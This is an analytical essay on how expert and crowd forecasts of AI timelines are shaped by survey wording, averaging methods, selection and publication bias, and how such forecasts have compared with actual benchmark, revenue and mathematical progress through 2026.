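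Researchers asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 50% chance of arriving said 20. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and put the 50% point at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second, or roughly 2040 and 2057. Asking for a probability also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

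The fixed-probabilities format produced earlier and more confident forecasts. They rose from 10% at 5 years to 90% at 50 years. The median fixed-years answer was still at 50% after 40 years, and it seems unlikely to have reached 90% ten years later.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. Anchoring in either one could explain the difference. A respondent looking for a 90% date may start from the present, move forward until the date feels remote, and stop too soon. The fixed-years answers would then be closer to what the person believes. But someone answering in the fixed-years format may give a low chance for the first period, 10 years, and raise it too little for the later ones. Those answers would then imply a later date than the person believes. If both happen, giving the two formats equal weight, as Grace and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise.

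Another explanation is that most respondents may have no date in mind and make one up when they read the question. This probably explains much of the gap between formats, since few had thought much about timing. Adamczewski mentions that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". If so, neither format distorts a true belief, because respondents don't have one, and the published date depends on the questionnaire as well as on the researchers. The gap should then be smaller among the people who have thought most about timing.

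Wording had less effect on other questions in the same survey. AI Impacts asked in three ways about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad, and the researchers' median answer was 5% or 10% each time. But in a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of this risk that were lower by a factor of nearly a million after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X".

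### Every task or every occupation

The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it 69 years later.

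The gap appears in both formats, so the two wording effects can add up. A journalist could accurately report from this one survey that the median researcher gives machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything within 20 years, or a 10% chance within 50 years.

The preprint by Grace and colleagues lists several possible causes. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A researcher who fears a world war could therefore give a later date for FAOL without any inconsistency. But the raw answers make this unlikely to be the main cause. On average, respondents in the fixed-years format gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 12.3% chance. Suppose the two milestones are otherwise the same and a disruption always prevents FAOL. Then, roughly,

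12.3% = 34.7% × chance of no disruption

and the chance of no disruption is about 35%. The average researcher would have to think it 65% likely that something will badly disrupt science within 20 years.

The earlier questions are a more plausible cause. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could take over four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. This is much like the unpacking experiments, in which people judged an outcome more likely after considering its parts. Thinking of the hardest job to automate probably makes a late date seem more likely. Respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, their own field, perhaps because people know the difficulties of their own work best.

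If the earlier questions caused the gap, it's unclear which date is closer to what researchers would conclude after careful thought. The 2047 date may be too early because people asked about "every task" forgot about surgeons, or 2116 may be too late because people who had just named a very hard job gave it too much weight. An experiment could measure the effect of the earlier questions by dropping them for half of the FAOL group.

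Respondents may also have understood the two questions differently. AI Impacts tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer, and from these tests Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may take full automation to mean that firms have replaced their workers, although the question rules this out. If so, both dates could be sincere and consistent. Researchers would expect machines to be able to do most mental work by the middle of the century, and to have replaced nearly all workers several decades later.

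Answers to another question in the survey give some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human level their own area of AI had progressed since they started working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But a typical area could reach human level decades before the slowest one, and both HLMI and FAOL require every area to reach it.

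### Repeating the same question

When the wording stays the same, different samples can give very similar dates. The combined HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports on a separate 2019 survey, in which 524 of 2,652 invited researchers took part, all of whom had published at two leading conferences. The milestone was similar (machines able to do every or almost every human task), and the date was again 2060. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 participants. That group's combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

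This agreement suggests that the 2016 HLMI date didn't depend on who happened to reply. The date could still be wrong, because an error caused by the wording would recur in every survey that used it. The FAOL date in 2016 was 2136, so the gap between the two wordings was far larger than the differences among the three samples' HLMI dates.

Changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates, since an error that stays constant cancels out. From 2022 to 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Researchers from the two original venues had much the same opinions as the enlarged sample, so the new venues don't explain the change. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, gives median answers of 50,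 100 and 200 years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. By 2023 these had fallen to 40, 70 and 100 years.

### How averaging changes the headline

AI Impacts combines thousands of separate answers into one curve, and some of its choices in doing so can move the result by decades. The type of curve fitted to each respondent's answers hardly affects the result, even though some of the gamma curves fit badly. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through a respondent's three points. Adamczewski found one researcher who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%.

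Averaging the curves matters much more. Suppose five researchers give these chances of FAOL by two dates:

| Date | Five researchers' answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 0%, 0%, 2%, 10%, 78% | 18% | 2% |
| 2500 | 5%, 60%, 95%, 100%, 100% | 72% | 95% |

A few people with high probabilities raise the mean for early dates, and a few doubters lower it for late dates, so a curve of means starts rising earlier and takes longer to approach certainty than a curve of medians. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real answers about full automation of labor (FAOL), with one large group near 0% and another near 100% for 2080 and 2100.

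Adamczewski's preferred curve uses medians, matches each person's answers exactly, and pools HLMI and FAOL with equal weight because he sees them as two wordings of one question. For FAOL, his figures for the older method differ slightly from the published ones.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, means | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, means | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
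| Both pooled, medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled curve reaches 80% before either of the others, although it includes all the late FAOL answers. Its 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart, compared with 79 for HLMI alone and almost 800 for FAOL. Nearly all of this narrowing comes from using medians, which give little weight to extreme opinions. Adamczewski has very low confidence that medians are an improvement, and chose them for mathematical convenience, because the median of the years gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities. The mean seems better for deciding how unsure to be about AI, because wide disagreement among experts is a reason for doubt.

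The pooled date of 2073 falls in a gap between two very different sets of answers, and it would move if AI Impacts added a third wording or weighted the two differently. Adamczewski pools the questions anyway because he expects people to quote a single number whatever the researchers publish, and to choose the earlier one when they can. Of the 20 academic works he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. AI Impacts' own summary of the previous round, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave a headline date of 2059 and conceded that leaving out the FAOL answers biased it. Readers who know the surveys only from citations will therefore think that researchers expect full automation sooner than the complete results suggest.

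### A share of votes reported as a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had a dispute over how to describe its panel's answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported on the first of the panel's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. One question described three scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from slow to rapid progress. The institute reported that the experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

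The experts had answered a different question, however. They had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario was the closest match to reality. A critic who writes as titotal objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Three experts could all answer 23% while holding very different views:

- One is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to see it as rapid anyway.
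- Another thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and expects the panel to be unanimous either way.
- A third thinks there is a 35% chance of rapid progress. In that case 60% of the panel would recognise it, and otherwise 3% would wrongly report it (0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 3% ≈ 23%).

The phrase "closest match" also means that a panelist could choose the rapid scenario even if many of its details had not come true, as long as the other two scenarios fitted worse.

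The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the objection and corrected both its report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording states that "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The correction matters for anyone who used the old figure as a probability of very early AI, because the answers barely constrain that probability. In its survey of April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists for timelines to a rapid-progress scenario.

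### Guessing what colleagues think

Predicting a vote also requires knowing what one's colleagues think, which experts may misjudge. Suppose 35% of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists would choose the rapid scenario, but the average panelist overestimates their colleagues' scepticism and guesses 23%. That guess would be too low even as a prediction of the vote.

A misjudgement like this could lead researchers to hide early dates and give later ones in interviews and articles. A researcher who privately expects advanced AI by 2030, but thinks colleagues would find this foolish, might say 2040 in public. Colleagues who hear only the public dates then have more reason to think early dates are rare, and may become more cautious themselves.

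A survey could ask researchers for their own dates and for a guess at their colleagues' dates. If the guesses were later than their own dates, that would be only weak evidence that researchers change their answers to fit in, because they might misjudge their peers. People who agree to take such a survey may also expect advanced AI sooner than the rest of their field, in which case the guesses could be accurate for the colleagues who didn't reply.

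Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. In the preprint, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". The question didn't ask whether their own dates were earlier or later than the typical one, so the answers can't be used to tell whether researchers felt pressure to give earlier or later dates. A direct test would be to ask one random group of researchers for dates anonymously and another for dates to publish under their names.

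## Selection and publication bias in collections of past predictions

An archive of public predictions contains only the dates that someone chose to state and a later researcher found, whereas surveys collect dates from people who might never have published one. Archives go back to the 1950s, much further than regular surveys, so people use them to check how old predictions turned out and whether forecasters have always said that human-level AI is twenty years away. But the people in an archive are rarely typical of their field.

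### The 95 predictions

The Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, roughly a machine that thinks as well as a person. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these dates in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

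Few predictors had stated a clear median, so Armstrong turned each statement into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the median expert's estimate from a survey, and the stated year if someone had given it a 50% chance. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that these choices could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the two speakers probably meant much the same thing. Armstrong also included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he disowns in *AI timeline prediction data*.

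Experts' dates often differed by fifty years, and seven of the 95 predictions fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were predicting badly. Many of the dates must be wrong by decades, since they contradict each other, but the middle of the group could still be about right.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the dates predicted by 62 experts looked just like those predicted by 33 non-experts. In *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, AI Impacts traced this result to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used recorded how a person reached a prediction, and "expert authority" seems to have meant relying on an expert's intuition, whether the person's own or someone else's. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was therefore counted as a non-expert and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Ray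 Kurzweil and others appeared in both groups.

AI Impacts cut the archive to 65 predictions, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. It then sorted the forecasters by field, separating researchers who worked specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. The medians below cover predictions made since 2000, while the percentages also include earlier ones.

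| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although the last two are tiny.

### Always twenty years away

Of the original 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A common explanation is that predictors favor this range because it is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer this range.

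People can also predict that AI is the same number of years away, decade after decade, without any such motive. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it hasn't arrived after 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so their median date is 20 years away. Unless something changes their mind, their median date will still be 20 years away next year. This person is consistent but isn't learning anything from the state of AI.

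Old and new predictions in the archive give similar time frames. AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year a prediction was made and the number of years it gave until AI's arrival. More recent forecasts don't follow this pattern. Sarma and colleagues report that expert forecasts for AGI moved from mid-century toward the near term over about five years. If experts had habitually said "twenty years", their forecasts would have moved one year later every year.

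### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT gave a talk about people who expected to upload their minds into computers and so escape death. She had found that the dates they predicted matched the years they would turn seventy. Maes didn't keep the data. Kevin Kelly later named the Maes-Garreau law after her and the journalist Joel Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his website The Technium. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the predictor's lifetime.

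Collections of past predictions are good evidence against the idea that people tend to predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for the people behind 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and how long they expected to wait. If the idea were right, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a 30-year-old would expect to wait about 50 years and a 60-year-old about 20.

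Kelly's own evidence supported a weaker claim. In half of the cases he collected, the predicted date came before the predictor would turn 100. But any 40-year-old who says "in twenty years" fits that pattern, whether or not they fear death. The stricter law may still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which would save the predictor's life. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests this is one reason Maes's findings fit the law and the archive of AI predictions does not.

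### Optimists who enter the field

AGI researchers in the archive expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. About 85% of them gave an earlier date than the median for the other group, according to Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes the gap to how people choose careers. Someone's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on unrelated things, such as a hopeful temperament. People who already expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on AGI. As a result, experts would give earlier dates than a random group of people who had learned the same facts.

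Most of the resulting bias should be in the smaller group. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers expect human-level AI in 40 years on average, and the 100 who choose to work on AGI expect it in 22. The other 900 then average 42 years, only two years later than the field as a whole, while the AGI researchers' average is 18 years earlier. The small group has a lot of weight in published predictions, because almost as many of the archive's predictions since 2000 come from AGI researchers as from all other AI researchers.

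The rival explanation is that AGI researchers know more. They may have seen signs of progress years before everyone else, in which case their forecasts deserve more trust and need no correction. A third possibility is the planning fallacy, since some of them were predicting the success of their own projects.

Grace tried to use the shapes of the curves to tell these explanations apart. The planning fallacy might shrink every predicted wait by the same proportion, selection would give extra weight to the early part of the other researchers' curve, and better knowledge might produce a narrower band of dates. The data roughly fitted all of them. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap of about five years between the two groups' most optimistic members and at least sixty years between their least optimistic. Proportional shrinkage would produce this pattern, but with 13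 people in one group and 16 in the other, the pattern is very weak evidence for it.

The gap was smaller when researchers polled people directly. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* summarises a 2012–13 poll in which the median date was 2040 for participants from AGI conferences, 2048 for those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for members of the Greek AI association. So some of the 18-year gap may be due to which AGI researchers publish predictions, or to chance.

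Even if selection explains the whole gap, that shows only that AGI researchers' predictions were early compared with those of other informed people, which could be too late. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about the leaders of AI companies, who are obviously selected for optimism and have a motive to raise money, but have also been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, even if they were too optimistic.

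### Which dates get published

Publication could skew a collection of predictions toward early dates even if the experts were a fair sample. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Someone who expects AI in ten years has an urgent reason to write about it, and a publisher has a reason to print it, while someone who expects it in a century may never bring it up. People also tend to publish views they think others don't hold, which favours surprising dates, though these can be very late as well as very early.

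The way researchers record predictions can also bias a collection. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test (convincing a judge that it is human) by 2029. The original archive included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's equally definite prediction that this wouldn't happen. It also left out claims that AI is impossible, because they have no date. Armstrong notes in *AI timeline predictions* (2012) that such claims were common in the early days of computing, so the early part of the archive is missing many sceptics.

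To estimate the size of this bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. Of seven surveys, three had later medians than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One had a median two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the comparable statements. AI Impacts very roughly estimated the bias at less than a decade. It matched the groups only loosely, and counted one set of interviews as both surveys and statements.

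The archive also draws heavily on a few social circles. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI, which also paid for the search for predictions. A search by people who knew the machine-learning community better might have found quite different dates.

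### The failures of the 1960s

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The line is often dated to 1965, when he published it again. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be working on the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

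Muehlhauser checked the original texts and thinks people exaggerate some of this optimism. Simon expected humans to keep an advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services, so he was predicting less than HLMI, which requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than humans. The most extravagant quotation, which may be false, comes from a 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach. It quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

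Simon, Minsky and Good were still far too early, but they were not typical of computer scientists, judging by a 1972 poll. In that poll, 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) gives the median as 50 years, longer than in almost all surveys since. The poll had 63 answers to this question, several times the number of individual predictions in the archive from before 1980. It apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some people who would have said 35 may have chosen 50.

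Sceptics of the time left few dated predictions. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that AI would advance quickly. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and said that he didn't know what would happen. His answer was sensible, but a list of predicted dates can't include it because it gives no date.

### Why expired predictions are always early

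Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They inferred that newer predictions probably shared the same errors, because these 15 had about the same time horizons as the rest of the archive. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that this overlooks a selection bias, since predictions that have already expired are mostly those with short horizons.

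An invented example makes the problem clearer. Suppose that 100 people made predictions in 2000 and that human-level AI will arrive in 2040.

| Predicted date | People | Status in 2026 | Eventual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | Expired | 20 years too early |
| 2030 | 20 | Open | 10 years too early |
| 2040 | 20 | Open | None |
| 2050 | 20 | Open | 10 years too late |
| 2060 | 20 | Open | 20 years too late |

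The group has no bias, since its errors average zero. Yet anyone who checks in 2026 will find 20 failed predictions, all of them too early, because no prediction can turn out too late until advanced AI has arrived. The statement "every AI forecast that we can check was too early" would be true of any group that included a few people with early dates. Forecasts of milestones that AI has already passed don't have this problem, and several recent ones proved too late.

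*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that some well-known people who predict early dates today also predicted early dates in the past that proved wrong. Repeated misses by one person are a reason to discount that person's next date. They are much weaker evidence about forecasters in general, especially if a critic picked the people because they missed.

### What recent progress changes

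How wrong the old forecasts were depends partly on when human-level AI arrives. The median respondent in the 1972 poll expected it in 2022. If it arrives in 2030, the wait will have been 58 years instead of 50, a small error for a forecast made before personal computers. If it arrives in 2075, the wait will have been 103 years, more than twice as long as predicted. The rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 makes the smaller error more likely, which weakens the case that AI forecasts lean heavily toward early dates. Simon's forecast, however, would still be 50 years too early if human-level AI arrived in 2030.

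Progress in AI also affects how to interpret the gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and those of their colleagues. AI Impacts thought selection might have made the AGI group's dates up to two decades too early. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, the group's median forecast of 2033 will have been about right, and adding two decades to correct for optimism will have made it much less accurate.

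Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, made a similar mistake. In 2015 he dismissed worries about advanced AI, partly because so few people outside one small community took them seriously. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says he was wrong and now trusts that community's predictions much more. His examples are mostly people whose bets on AI succeeded, so they are a selected sample too. He also mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists whose speculation about the future was often badly wrong. Some of the 1990s futurists in MIRI's archive used the Extropians' mailing list.

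## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

The organisers of a forecasting tournament fix the questions in advance and score every answer, so nobody can pick out only the failures afterwards, as a critic can with an archive of old predictions. Most of the questions look only a few years ahead, so AI has had time to beat the forecasts as well as to miss them. The questions mainly concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, though some groups came close, and they expected too much on several other measures.

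### Benchmarks, computing power and paper counts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score that any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

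| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool AI) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Google's Minerva system raised it to 50.3%, a result published on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would probably have been too high. The delay would have made no difference to a longer-range forecast that Steinhardt bought from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% in 2026, and AI passed 50% four years earlier.

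Some forecasters adjusted well after this surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the crowd on Metaculus did a little better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month of information, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low.

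Metaculus forecasters also competed for prizes in a larger tournament, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, he noted the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which the true value fell. Taken together, the percentiles were spread evenly between 0 and 100, as they should be if forecasts have no bias.

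The even spread hid errors in opposite directions. Benchmark scores were higher than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers were lower. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than expected, but chance could explain that.

Prieto doubts that some of the overestimated measures have much to do with AI. Several questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. These errors therefore don't show that AI itself progressed more slowly than forecast. But the crowd wasn't pessimistic about everything connected with AI, so making every forecast more optimistic would have improved some and worsened others.

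### Experts and superforecasters

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with top records in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

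| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with the 0.32 million the superforecasters had predicted and the 0.60 million the experts had.

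The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from optimism about their own field, and not only from knowing more about it. This fits the idea that optimists are more likely to enter a field. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

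Some of the superforecasters' errors came from not knowing about recent results. In the first round, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and thinks the experts may have done better only because they heard about it in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round.

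Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend formula either. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success therefore isn't good evidence that extending a trend would have predicted scores on AI benchmarks. For example, a line through the early MATH scores would have missed the jump from 7% to 50%.

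### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Readers of AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, did much better on benchmarks. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people recruited through the site's newsletter and social media answered its survey about the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were far from typical, since half of them expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

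| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
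| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast appears almost perfect largely because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, while the survey was open. According to AI Digest (2025), that score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, so these early respondents were too pessimistic by at least a year. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

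The respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey materials gave an outdated starting figure, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents also expected public concern about technology to rise far more than it did.

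The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger and more formal exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and it also surveys the public. AI has already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026.

In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than predicted. A reader objected that the jump was smaller than it looked. There were only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved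 five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but between them they had solved three. The best score by a single model therefore rose fivefold, while the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose from three to five. The objection is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the forecasting error, but GPT-5.2's score was still higher than the 14% predicted for 2026.

The panel also underestimated time horizons. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

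The experts' median forecast implies that horizons double about every seven months, because going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the 255 days left in the year takes about 1.2 doublings. Seven months was METR's original estimate of the doubling time. Its newer estimate of 131 days would have given almost six hours if horizons at 80% grow at the same rate. The experts may not have calculated a growth rate, but their median fits the old trend much better than the new one.

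In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. His comparison is informal, since he chose which forecasts to discuss and was also assessing his own.

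Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel, answering from August 2025 onward, therefore expected less by the end of 2026 than AI Digest's readers had expected by the end of 2025, even though the panel had seen more of AI's progress. Revenue also grew faster than the panel expected. Its superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

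Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, and it would have worked well if progress had slowed. The second reason was exponential growth bias, which can evidently affect people who study AI trends for a living. When a score had risen from 2% to 4%, he expected a later rise from 10% to something like 12%, but steady exponential growth would take it from 10% to 20%.

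### Famous mathematical problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. The median answer was about 2054, roughly 30 years away, according to Todd. In his October article, Todd reports that AI solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. An AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

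A median of 2054 still allows some chance of an early solution, so the size of the researchers' error depends on how likely they thought one was. Forecasts from LEAP suggest that they gave it a small chance. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one, a similar question, between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports the experts' answers as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the 20% was spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030, they gave only about a 5% chance by the end of 2026. Todd himself had given 7% by December 2027.

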